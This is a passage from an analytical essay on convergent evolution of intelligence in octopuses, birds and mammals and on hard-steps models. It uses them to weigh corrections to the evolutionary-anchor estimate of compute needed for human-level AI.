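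The growth of our own ancestors' brains is not evidence of this kind. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) explains why with a chart of the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the usual brain mass for an animal of its size. The average living mammal has an EQ of 1. The line leading to humans climbs steeply, and the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan took this sort of record as a sign of a general trend towards intelligence. But people plot relative brain size because humans are extreme in it, and a chart of relative nose length would show the same climb towards elephants.

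Lineweaver then removed dolphins, birds, and the group that contains hoofed mammals and carnivores. Every remaining lineage stayed at about the same EQ after it split from ours. The removed groups provide the useful evidence, because our existence did not require their brains to grow.

The biologist Ernst Mayr objected to Sagan that intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 animal phyla, or perhaps two counting cephalopods. This shows that intelligence is rare per lineage, but a planet has many lineages. Lineweaver estimates that about 100 million species have lived on Earth. If one species in 10 million became as clever as a crow, a planet like Earth would produce about ten such species.

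### Cephalopods

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny, worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. In *Children of time*, Mussini (2023) thinks it probably had no brain. According to *Why Octopuses Matter to Philosophy*, large nervous systems have evolved only in vertebrates and cephalopods, and the octopus's nervous system is less centralized than ours.

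The nautilus, a cephalopod that has kept its shell, has a simple brain made of a ring of nerve tissue around the gullet. The earliest cephalopods probably had much the same kind of brain. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish lost their outer shells and evolved complex brains with many interconnected lobes. Mussini suggests that without a shell they faced more danger from predators but could live in more varied habitats, and that both changes favoured intelligence.

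Some of this complexity is probably recent. Scans of the vampire squid, a distant relative of octopuses, show a fairly small, smooth brain, while several coastal octopuses have folded lobes. Mussini infers that folding evolved within the octopuses, probably more than once.

*Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes experiments that test whether cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. Researchers teach a cuttlefish that the same cue leads to different outcomes in different settings, and they balance the rewards so that no cue has been rewarded more than another. After a delay, they test the animal with identical-looking cues. It can choose correctly only by recalling where and under what conditions it learned each rule. *Time in mind* concludes that cuttlefish have this "episodic-like" memory, although they lack a hippocampus, a structure that supports it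 in mammals.

Mussini also cites experiments in which cuttlefish passed up food to get something better later, and field observations of an octopus species that carries objects and assembles them into a shelter when needed. Many cephalopods live largely alone, and *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* takes their learning and memory as evidence that such abilities can evolve without a rich social life.

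### Crows and parrots

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor between 300 and 320 million years ago. Lineweaver puts that ancestor's encephalization quotient below 0.1. In mammals, higher cognition depends heavily on the neocortex, a layered sheet of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, which led anatomists a century ago to suppose that most bird behaviour was reflexive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Harvey Karten's work began to change that view in the 1960s.

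If birds and mammals had inherited their advanced brain circuits from a common ancestor, crows would be much weaker evidence. Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined this by comparing how the animals' forebrains develop. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, one study found that the circuits are not inherited versions of the same structure. The genes that give the neurons their identity differ between species, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately.

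The other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), catalogued cell types in the chicken pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals. It compared them with those of mice and reptiles, based on which genes each cell type uses. Birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity in other cells, with mammals and reptiles. Many of their excitatory neurons, which stimulate other cells, have diverged. The study also found very similar neurons in two distant parts of the bird brain, even though these neurons came from different places in the embryo, according to AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution*. Birds and mammals therefore evolved their advanced circuits separately, but partly from components they had both inherited.

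The behavioural evidence is strong. Shulman and Bostrom describe an experiment in which a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild New Caledonian crows make probes from twigs and leaves and pass on their methods. The designs vary from place to place in ways that differences in habitat don't fully explain, which Mussini takes as a hint that the crows improve on earlier designs. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens were similar to great apes in both kinds of skill.

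Parrots are another case. Goffin's cockatoos make several different tools and use them in sequence as a set, and keas in New Zealand have used sticks to set off baited traps. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* notes that the three groups often perform about equally well on cognitive tasks. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, found that crows and parrots reached their large relative brain sizes differently. In the crow family, brains grew faster than bodies, while parrots mainly evolved smaller bodies.

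### Primates, elephants and dolphins

Chimpanzees are weak evidence of convergence, even though they are the animals most like us. Our lineages split only about 6 million years ago, so chimpanzees and humans could have inherited most of their shared abilities from a common ancestor.

Monkeys are a more useful test case. More than 36 million years ago, the monkeys of the Americas split from the group that includes African and Asian monkeys, apes and humans. Fossil skulls suggest that both groups began with relative brain sizes near the mammalian average. Capuchins and spider monkeys in the Americas later reached three to four times that level, as did most apes. Capuchins also have their own traditions of tool use. Mussini reports that high general intelligence probably also evolved separately in baboons, macaques and apes.

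The line leading to elephants split from ours about 100 million years ago. An early relative of elephants that lived about 35 million years ago had an EQ of about 0.2, roughly a tenth that of living elephants. Elephants break off branches to swat flies, have a good sense of number and have passed the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes its own reflection.

The ancestors of dolphins split from ours about 85 million years ago. The last common ancestor of dolphins and hippos had an EQ of roughly 0.5. EQ rose to about 1.4 some 35 million years ago, then rose again to 4–5 in the dolphin line, higher than in any primate except humans. Some dolphins use tools and learn the technique from one another. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* argues that their cortex evolved very differently from the primate cortex but supports similar abilities.

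| Lineage | Last ancestor shared with humans (million years ago) | When complex cognition or large brains appeared (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | At least 550 to 560 | Probably within the last 100 or so |
| Crow family | 300 to 320 | Probably within the last 15 or so |
| Parrots | 300 to 320 | 40 to 30 |
| Elephants | About 100 | From about 30 |
| Dolphins | About 85 | From about 35, with a second rise 20 to 15 |
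| Capuchins and spider monkeys | More than 36 | Within the last 27 |

### What these cases rule out

The separate origins make it very unlikely that there was a great barrier between simple nervous systems and the cognition of crows or octopuses. Suppose that, on a planet like Earth, a lineage would cross that gap only once every 100 billion years on average. The selection effect guarantees only one crossing, by the observers' own ancestors. The chance of at least two more in 560 million years would be about 1 in 64,000, yet Earth has had at least two more, by cephalopods and birds. If the average were a trillion years, the chance would be about 1 in 6.4 million.

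The calculation assumes that the crossings were independent chance events. If a factor shared by all these animals made crossing easy, that factor could itself have been very improbable.

Shulman offers three possible conclusions. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems. There may be a hard step between the cleverest other animals and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, and we may see it in our past only because observers could not have evolved without it.

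### Luck in the common ancestor

As far as biologists can tell, all the clever animals inherited their neurons from a single origin, so their later history doesn't show how hard neurons were to evolve. Their common ancestor could also have had a less visible feature that affected how easily intelligence evolved later. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with the evolution of eyes, which evolved many times and look very different in flies, octopuses and people. These eyes all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had.

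Lineweaver argues that animals that evolved eyes separately shared some 3.5 billion years of ancestry before about 500 million years of independence, so only about an eighth of their history was separate. They inherited the same genetic "toggle switches", and it is not surprising that some of them flipped the same ones. Life on another planet would not have those switches, so Lineweaver concludes that the repeated growth of large brains on Earth gives no reason to expect it elsewhere.

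Mussini replies that octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains from a common ancestor that probably had no brain, so shared brain anatomy cannot explain the similarity. This answers part of the objection, but shared neurons and genes could still explain the similarity, and the 2025 bird studies show that inherited cell types can persist for hundreds of millions of years.

But Lineweaver's argument does not imply that brains were any harder to evolve later. It implies only that an improbable step may have occurred before 560 million years ago. Even if the common ancestor was extraordinarily lucky, crows and octopuses still show that its descendants could become intelligent without such luck again.

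### Shared planetary conditions and the dinosaurs' extinction

All these animals also evolved on the same planet. If Earth's geology or the layout of the Solar System was unusually favourable, every lineage benefited, so the evolution of several clever lineages here would be no evidence that other planets are as favourable.

The extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago may be an example. Older charts of brain size appear to show intelligence stagnating throughout the Mesozoic era, which ended with that extinction, and rising soon afterwards. One explanation is that dinosaurs or other Mesozoic animals had kept life stuck in a state that did not favour intelligence. If so, clever birds and mammals would owe their existence to the same lucky extinction that made humans possible.

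Newer fossil data do not show stagnation in mammals. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues report that brains had already grown relative to bodies in several bursts during the Mesozoic. These bursts came with a better sense of smell and the origin of the neocortex.

Relative brain size also did not rise straight after the extinction. Bertrand and colleagues combined earlier data with 34 new scans of skulls from the following 32 million years. For the first 10 million years or so, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell. It then rose separately in several groups, including primates, carnivores, rodents and the hoofed mammals whose descendants include whales. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that survivors first grew larger to fill empty niches, and that bigger brains became useful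 only once ecosystems filled and competition increased.

Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, measured casts of 172 brains or brain cavities and found that the neocortex grew from about 20 per cent of the brain's outer surface 60 million years ago to an average of 50 per cent today. The measurements fit a long rise after the extinction, but they don't go back far enough to test the claim about the Mesozoic. Jerison, Early and colleagues also warn that their methods are old and do not correct for how closely the species are related.

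The bird record gives the claim more support. Ksepka and colleagues studied more than 2,000 living birds, fossil birds and related dinosaurs. They found no significant increase in relative brain size as birds evolved from dinosaurs, but found major shifts in the relation between brain and body size after the extinction. Brain shape also matters, though. *Novel neuroanatomical integration and scaling define avian brain shape evolution and development* reports that two parts of the brain had already become bird-like in shape in dinosaurs, and that the cerebrum changed after birds appeared.

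So "stagnated" is wrong for mammals and too strong for bird brains as a whole. Still, all the known birds and mammals with very large relative brains lived after the extinction. The extinction may have been a shared cause of these large brains, in which case those of crows, elephants and dolphins evolved less independently of ours than the family tree suggests. But elephants' and dolphins' brains began their main growth at least 30 million years after the extinction, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

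Cephalopods are harder to check because soft brains rarely fossilize. Mussini partly attributes the evolutionary pressure on them to the spread of fishes during the Mesozoic, when several cephalopod groups were already reducing or losing their shells. If so, one route to complex cognition was under way before the dinosaurs died out.

### Brains that may not extend to human level

An animal can be clever without having a brain that evolution could develop into a human-level one. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that do not easily transfer to other tasks. If crows and octopuses have brains of this kind, their separate origins are weak evidence of how hard a human-level brain was to evolve.

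Specialized behaviour makes the worry more serious. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that researchers have often tested crow-family species on what each already does well, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and hiding food in scrub jays. Those results could reflect several narrow skills instead of a general ability to solve new problems. Betty's hook and the ravens' results across different types of tasks are evidence against the narrowest version of this view, but they do not show that a crow's brain could be extended much further.

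Brains of similar size also differ physically. The ravens paper notes that primates have more neurons than other mammals with equally large brains, and that humans have about 86 billion. Packing neurons efficiently might therefore have made primate brains easier to extend. But *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* argues that human intelligence combines and strengthens abilities that other vertebrates also have, and does not depend on a uniquely ape-like brain. It cites a type of neuron that is linked to complex social behaviour and evolved separately in primates, whales, elephants and raccoons.

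Nobody knows what level of cognition the other brain designs could reach. The existence of several designs makes it less likely that complex cognition required one exact kind of brain. It is weaker evidence that more than one design could have led to science.

### The last stretch to humans

Only humans have built a technological civilization. Mussini attributes this to cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves what earlier generations made, with no obvious limit. Other animals learn from one another, but even New Caledonian crows' tools show at most slight improvement of this kind.

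Lineweaver thinks the fact that human-like intelligence evolved only once counts heavily against the idea that evolution tends towards it. If it were so useful, species on separate continents should have evolved it independently, as flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Octopuses have had about 600 million years since their line split from ours, and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, yet neither has evolved the ability to build a radio telescope. Lineweaver also objects to defining a category so narrowly that only one species on Earth belongs to it and then expecting aliens to belong to it too.

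Dolphins are a poor test, as Lineweaver partly concedes, because animals that live under water and have no hands might not build telescopes, however intelligent they were. The figure of 600 million years is also misleading, because the complex cognition of modern octopuses seems to have evolved much more recently. Mussini dates all known combinations of high intelligence, social life, tool use and culture to the last 102 million years at most. This recent origin would also explain why no species filled the niche a billion years ago.

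A more basic difficulty is that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent any other from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions, outlasted all other human species and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes between how strongly a niche pushes species towards the same solution and how many species it can hold. A niche for human-like intelligence could strongly push species towards it but have room for only one.

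We should expect no rivals on other continents whether the last stretch to human-level intelligence is hard or takes only tens of millions of years. In a simple model, five lineages are as clever as today's crows or dolphins, and each would take 100 million years, on average, to reach human level. The first would reach it after about 20 million years. The chance that another would follow within 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, is about 1 per cent. After that, the first species may have spread everywhere.

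This reply removes Lineweaver's evidence against an easy last stretch but gives no evidence for one. If the first species to build a civilization always prevents others from doing so, every civilization will find itself alone on its planet, however hard the last stretch was.

The dates also give some evidence about whether the last stretch was a hard step. Suppose it could begin once animals like today's cleverest had evolved, about 20 million years ago, and Earth has a billion habitable years left. If the last stretch were a hard step, only about 2 per cent of successful planets would complete it this quickly. The actual date is about 19 times as likely if the expected wait was 20 million years as if it was arbitrarily long. If the last stretch could instead have begun 102 million years ago, Mussini's outer limit, the factor falls to about 4.

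That is moderate evidence that the last stretch was not hard, but its strength depends on where one says the stretch began. People have chosen the level of the cleverest other animals after seeing how clever those animals are. If the step began with a much older and less visible feature of the brain, the wait was longer and the evidence is weaker. The risk of catastrophes could also make a hard last step look quick, as in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model.

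## Converting improbability into a correction to the compute estimate

The evolution anchor treats one planet's history as enough search to find human-level intelligence. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the arithmetic behind it. Cotra supposes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over roughly 10^16 seconds.

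If evolution would usually fail in that time, 10^41 FLOP is too low. The forecaster Ege Erdil asked whether the estimate should therefore be multiplied by 1/*p*, the average number of planets evolution needs for each success. Shulman and Bostrom similarly warn that simulating evolution on vast numbers of planets could raise the requirement by many orders of magnitude. Erdil worried that nobody can put a firm lower limit on *p*, so the correction has no known maximum and the anchor is no longer a useful upper bound.

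As an example, Erdil used a *p* of 10^-20, which comes from assuming one visible civilization per cubic billion light-years and relies on too high a count of planets. It still conveniently illustrates the correction. Multiplying by 1/*p* would raise the anchor from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP.

### One long run or many short ones

The best-known reply is that doing many separate computations and picking one is much less useful than doing a single computation that is many times longer. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute this argument to the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, of Shulman and Bostrom).

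Hanson's five locks show why. About one attempt in ten thousand opens all five within the hour, so a burglar who has to start again after every failure needs about ten thousand hours. If each lock stays open once picked, the burglar needs only about 111 hours, the sum of the expected times for the five locks. Starting again wastes most of the work, because nearly every failed attempt had already opened some of the locks.

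Erdil turned this into a rule. With *n* hard steps, the chance of success grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so a run ten times longer is 10^n times as likely to succeed. Raising the chance from 10^-20 to a good one therefore takes a run about 10^(20/n) times longer, which corrects the compute estimate by 20/*n* orders of magnitude. Erdil used ten hard steps, so the run would need to be about 100 times longer.

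The rule is approximate because the power law breaks down as the chance of success approaches 1. A more careful version starts from the hard-steps formula. If all *n* steps have the same expected waiting time τ, the chance of completing them within the window *T* is

p ≈ (T/τ)^n / n!,

which can be rearranged to give

τ/T ≈ (1 / (n! × p))^(1/n).

A single run that keeps each success needs about *n* × τ on average. Compared with one window, it is longer by a factor of

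n × (1 / (n! × p))^(1/n).

For *p* = 10^-20, the correction is about 20 orders of magnitude with one hard step, 10 with two, 3.6 with six and 2.3 with ten. With six steps, each has an expected wait of about 720 windows. All six would be expected to take about 4,300 windows, or 24 trillion years if the window is 5.5 billion years.

More hard steps make the correction smaller only because *p* is held fixed. If twenty orders of magnitude of improbability are spread over ten steps, no single step has to be very hard. Adding another hard step to an existing list, however, would lower *p* and lengthen the run.

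The correction also remains very sensitive to *p* if *n* is small. With *p* at 10^-15, closer to what the better planet count implies, the correction is 15 orders of magnitude for one step and 2.8 for six. Under Hard Intelligence, with *p* at 10^-1000, even six equal steps would require a run 10^167 times longer. Erdil accepted this point. Schulman's reply makes the correction much smaller for any given *p*, but in an infinite universe *p* could be arbitrarily small.

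### Why keeping successes matters

Parallel search can make the same saving as serial search, so the contrast between them is slightly misleading. Suppose a programmer runs a thousand simulated planets side by side and, as soon as one completes the first hard step, copies it over all the others. A hard step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, so one of a thousand planets should complete it in about a thousandth of the time a single planet would need, for the same total computation. The same is true of each later step, so the total is again about *n* × τ of planet-time.

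A larger population on a single planet can have the same effect if an innovation spreads through it. Doubling the number of animals that could make the innovation halves the expected wait and doubles the compute needed to simulate each year. Natural evolution is wasteful because planets are isolated and each has to complete every step for itself.

Copying successes between planets requires the programmer to recognize them. That could be difficult, since Shulman suggests that an early hard step might have been a neural architecture that scales well, which could have gone unnoticed at the time. One long run doesn't require the programmer to recognize successes, but the lineage with the better architecture has to survive until the next step.

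Catastrophes can also remove the advantage of a long run. At the rates in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model, a catastrophe nearly always undoes one step before the next can happen, so completing two steps takes about 100 million windows instead of 2,000. This is a smaller problem on a computer, because the programmer can leave out catastrophes or restore a saved copy.

### Unequal steps

The calculation above assumed steps of equal difficulty, which gives the smallest correction for a given *n* and *p*. The value of *p* fixes the product of the waiting times, but the length of the run depends on their sum. With two steps, this is like choosing the sides of a rectangle with a fixed area. A square has the shortest perimeter, and the perimeter grows without limit as the rectangle gets longer and thinner.

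Suppose there are two hard steps, *p* is 10^-20 and one step has an expected wait of ten windows. The other must then have an expected wait of 5 × 10^18 windows, so the correction is 18.7 orders of magnitude instead of 10. With six steps, five of which have expected waits of ten windows, the sixth has an expected wait of 1.4 × 10^12 windows. That raises the correction from 3.6 to 12.1 orders of magnitude. As one step accounts for more of the improbability, the correction approaches 1/*p*, because a long run has less earlier progress to preserve.

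The fossil record cannot show whether the steps were equally hard. One way to allow for this is to assume that all ways of dividing the total difficulty (in orders of magnitude) among the steps are equally likely. The last column below gives the average correction under that assumption.

| Hard steps (n) | Erdil's rule (orders of magnitude) | Equal steps | Difficulty divided at random |
|---|---|---|---|
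| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.2 | About 15 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | About 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.3 | About 4 |

Ahuja and Schmidt summarize Erdil's argument as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. They note that Hanson considers 3 to 12 hard steps plausible. Erdil's rule gives a correction of 6.7 orders of magnitude for three steps and 1.7 for twelve. Six orders of magnitude is a reasonable round figure for the high end if the steps are equally hard, but the correction for six unequal steps would exceed that on average.

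The rule also combines values of *p* and *n* that may describe different things. The 10^-20 used for *p* also reflects planets that were never habitable and civilizations that never expanded. A simulation of evolution wouldn't have to overcome either obstacle, so the relevant *p* is larger. The estimates of *n* come from the history of life on Earth. Hanson and colleagues point out that the *n* relevant to visible civilizations would be higher if life passed hard steps before reaching Earth, or if humanity still has some ahead of it.

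### When a longer run does not help

Schulman's reply assumes that evolution can keep trying, which is false for what *Life Without Hard Steps?* calls a "try-once" step. For example, an early nervous system might fill every niche but be unable to develop into a human-level brain. Another trillion years on the same planet would not change that outcome, and the only remedy would be to restart evolution from an earlier point.

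Let *q* be the chance that evolution settles on a workable design. On average, it takes 1/*q* runs to get one, and a run with a workable design still has to complete the hard steps, so the two corrections multiply. Suppose that only one planet in a million gets a workable nervous system and that six equal hard steps account for the other fourteen orders of magnitude of improbability. The restarts then add 6 orders of magnitude to the compute estimate and the hard steps add 2.6, for a total of 8.6. If the six hard steps accounted for all twenty orders of magnitude, the total would be 3.6. If the choice of design accounted for all twenty, the correction would be the full factor of 10^20.

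The restarts would take less compute if a programmer could tell early on that a brain design could never be extended to human level, because each failed run could then end soon after that design took over. But such a design might work perfectly well in a worm or a fish, and nobody knows which features to look for. At least each restart would only have to go back to the point just before evolution settled on a design, not to the origin of life.

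Timing evidence cannot rule out such dead ends, because they don't affect when evolutionary steps happened on the planets where intelligence did evolve. This gap is the weakest point in the argument for a small correction. Someone who thinks evolution often locks in early designs has no reason to divide twenty orders of magnitude by *n*.

Hanson and colleagues describe a related case, in which life dies out unless it achieves something within a limited period. For example, Earth may have had only about a billion years to develop living systems that kept the planet habitable. A longer window would not help a planet where life had already died out. Such a barrier matters less for the compute estimate, because a programmer can keep the simulated climate stable.

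### Counting only the steps after the first neurons

Cotra's anchor begins with the first animals that had neurons, so the correction should leave out any luck in the origin of life or of complex cells.

Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that some developments relevant to AI came before neurons. Baum considers the genome's organization a valuable representation for evolutionary search. If an improbable step produced that organization, and a programmer cannot supply an equivalent, the correction should also include some luck from before the first neurons.

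Suppose there were six equal hard steps, with *p* at 10^-20 and a window of 5.5 billion years. Each step would have an expected wait of about 4 trillion years. If two of them came after the first neurons, a run starting with neurons would take about 8 trillion years on average to complete both. The anchor covers about 0.6 billion years, so the run would be about 13,000 times longer, which is a correction of 4.1 orders of magnitude. Cotra's calculation rounds the anchor's period to about a billion years, which would make the correction 3.9 orders of magnitude.

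This is slightly more than the 3.6 orders of magnitude for all six steps, even though the run is only a third as long. It is larger because the comparison is now with the period since neurons appeared, which is much shorter than the whole habitable window.

Leaving out the early steps makes a much bigger difference with restarts. The chance of completing both later steps within 0.6 billion years is about 1 in 87 million. A programmer who kept restarting from the first neurons would therefore need a correction of 7.9 orders of magnitude, well above 4.1 but far below the 20 that comes from multiplying by 1/*p* for the planet's entire history.

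The next table keeps *p* at 10^-20 and changes only how the difficulty is distributed.

| Distribution of difficulty | Expected wait after the first neurons | Correction to the anchor (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal steps, all before neurons | None | 0 |
| Six equal steps, one after neurons | 4 trillion years | 3.8 |
| Six equal steps, two after neurons | 8 trillion years | 4.1 |
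| Six steps, five with waits of ten windows and one far harder step after neurons | 8 × 10^21 years | 13.1 |
| One hard step, after neurons | 6 × 10^29 years | 21 |

For the same success probability *p*, the correction can range from zero to 21 orders of magnitude. Even a precise value of *p* would therefore be of little use for estimating compute without some idea of which steps were hard.

If the arrival of humans completed the last of six hard steps, the chance that at least one of the other five also fell within the last 600 million years is about 52 per cent. Two hard steps since the first neurons would therefore be fairly typical. But the last hard step could have come earlier, with easy steps leading from it to humans.

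Hanson has argued for fewer recent steps. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* cites an estimate that Earth has another 1.75 to 3.25 billion habitable years, and infers that there were only one or two hard steps that evolution could keep attempting, with none in the last half billion years. A long remaining window counts against several recent steps. If there were two hard steps, the gap between them would be shorter than half a billion years on only about 12 to 15 per cent of successful planets, so it is unlikely that both fell within the last half billion years. One still could have, because a single hard step could have been completed at any time up to the arrival of humans.

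The correction also depends on the choice of anthropic rule. Under SIA, the scenario that best predicted our observations in Cook's simulations had five hard steps, each with an expected wait of 75 billion years. If two of them came after the first neurons, the run would need about 150 billion years, and the correction would be 2.4 orders of magnitude. Delays take up 1.5 billion years of the 5.5-billion-year window in that scenario, and the remaining 4 billion years give a *p* of about 1 in 300 million. Intelligence is therefore rare even though the correction is modest.

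### Was the change from apes to humans too quick?

One argument implies that no correction is needed. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's suggestion that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so a change this fast could not have been one. Erdil added that if steps this short were hard, there would have to have been about a hundred of them, which does not fit the history of life or the time Earth has left.

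The argument is mistaken because the time a change takes is different from the time before it happens. In the hard-steps model, the waiting time runs from when a step becomes possible to when it happens, and the step itself can be almost instantaneous. Someone who wins the lottery after playing every week for thirty years has waited thirty years, although the winning draw took a minute.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* gives a simple model of how a rapid change could follow a hard step. It divides intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve steadily, and a "hard" module, so complex that it appears only through extraordinary luck. Until the hard module appears, the easy module works with a crude substitute. Selection then quickly reshapes the easy module to use the hard one. The fossil record would show a chimpanzee-like animal turning into a human within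 a few million years, with no trace of the long wait for the hard module.

There is no evidence that the brain contains two such modules, so the model shows only that a fast transition is compatible with a hard step. The model also suggests a test. If another necessary trait had evolved shortly before the supposed hard step, the step must have happened soon after it became possible, which would be evidence that it was not hard. The best candidate in *Computation complexity of AGI design* is hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago. The paper concludes that this interval is too long, compared with the 600 million years left before Earth loses its trees, to rule out a hard step. Its figures support that conclusion, since they imply that a hard step would happen that quickly on about 14 per cent of successful planets.

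The split between humans and chimpanzees is a poor date for the start of the wait because it depends on which of our relatives happen to survive, and their survival doesn't affect when the last necessary innovation became possible. If chimpanzees had died out, our closest living relatives would be gorillas and the "transition" would look several million years longer. It would look far shorter if Neanderthals had survived.

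For several possible starting dates, the table gives the chance that one final hard step would happen as quickly on a successful planet as it did on Earth. It assumes that Earth has a billion habitable years left.

| When the final step became possible | Event near that date | Chance that a hard step would happen this quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million years ago | Human and chimpanzee lines split | 0.6% |
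| 20 million years ago | Animals as clever as today's cleverest non-humans | 2% |
| 100 million years ago | Hands, on the estimate above | 9% |
| 600 million years ago | First neurons | 38% |

Erdil's conclusion would be well supported if the final step had become possible only when the human and chimpanzee lines split. It would be weaker if apes had been ready for that step for tens of millions of years, and weaker still if the missing innovation could have arisen in any of several groups of mammals. Biologists would need to know what the innovation was to say which row applies.

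Shulman and Bostrom's more limited conclusion, that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since the split, is well supported, because two would seldom fall so close together. Shulman also thinks it unlikely that more than one has occurred since primates appeared, which he dates to between 55 and 85 million years ago. This claim is less secure, because if there were seven hard steps in all, the chance of a second one in that time would be about 7 to 11 per cent.

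One hard step on the way from apes to humans is therefore still possible, but repeating it might take less compute than the waiting time suggests. The corrections above assume that every additional year takes as much compute as an average year in Cotra's anchor, when 10^21 small animals are computing. If only ape-like animals could take the final step, a programmer would need to keep simulating only those animals.

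Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million. Cotra takes the brain's computing power from a report by Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate is about 10^15 FLOP/s. Ten million such brains perform 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the anchor's rate. A 4-trillion-year wait would then require about 10^42 FLOP, roughly ten times the original anchor. At the anchor's usual rate, the same wait would require several thousand times the original anchor. If the hard step was instead a change in the nervous systems of tiny, worm-like animals, a programmer might have to simulate vast numbers of them for the whole wait, and this reduction would disappear.

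## Deciding whether evolutionary improbability carries over to engineered search

The corrections to the compute estimate apply to rerunning evolution, but may not apply to finding intelligence some other way.

That intelligence was unlikely to evolve doesn't imply that it is hard to engineer, or vice versa. Carter knew of no organism that had evolved a freely turning wheel, yet people have made wheels for thousands of years. Conversely, a fruit fly can make more fruit flies out of rotting fruit, and no engineer can build a machine that does the same kind of thing. The low odds of evolving intelligence matter to engineers only if whatever made the odds low is also an obstacle to engineering it.

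### Two arguments from evolution to AI

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of arguing from human evolution to AI. The argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

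The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises, plus the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced us.

Both arguments assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, and observation selection effects cast doubt on that assumption. Without it, the argument from problem difficulty no longer gives a reason for optimism, but it doesn't give a reason for pessimism either, since engineers might easily find what evolution found only by luck. The argument from evolutionary algorithms has a further problem, because a programmer might also have to simulate many planets, which makes it harder to defend the claim that computers will be powerful enough.

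That claim was already weak. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, when the fastest supercomputer could perform 10^16. A programmer could avoid much of natural selection's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems or recurring lethal mutations, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

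The argument from problem difficulty does not use these numbers, but it requires a premise linking what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve. Shulman and Bostrom note that evidence for this premise must come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity would not need the evolutionary argument.

### A test for each hard step

A step can be slow for several reasons, which a rough formula separates:

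rate = variants tried per year × share of variants that work × share of working variants that spread.

The expected waiting time for a trait is one divided by the rate at which working variants arise and spread. Of the factors that set this rate, only the rarity of working designs carries over to engineering. The number of variants tried in nature depends on how many organisms are alive, whereas a programmer can run more trials with more compute. Whether a working variant spreads depends on its environment. A mutation that improves the brain will usually disappear if the better brain uses more food than it helps the animal get, if animals die too young to use what they learn, or if another species already fills the niche. A programmer can keep nearly all working variants regardless of such conditions.

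Suppose a hard step has an expected wait of 4 trillion years, and only one working variant in a thousand spreads. Working variants then appear about once every 4 billion years, so a programmer who keeps the first one cuts the expected wait by a factor of a thousand.

Even the rarity of working designs may not fully carry over to engineered search. Genes mutate at random, whereas the standard way of training an artificial neural network calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the network's errors. Training might easily reach a design that random mutation almost never produces, though it might also miss designs that evolution produces readily.

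One should therefore ask whether each candidate step was slow because good designs for cognition are rare or because it required something an engineer can supply or skip.

| Candidate step | Obstacles an engineer avoids | Obstacles an engineer might share |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Finding chemistry that copies itself | Perhaps finding a good way to encode variations |
| Complex cells | Merging two kinds of cell; energy supply | Probably none |
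| Neurons | Growing living cells that carry fast signals | Finding a brain design that can be extended |
| Human language and culture | Costly brains, slow childhoods, occupied niches | Finding a rare mechanism for learning and using symbols |

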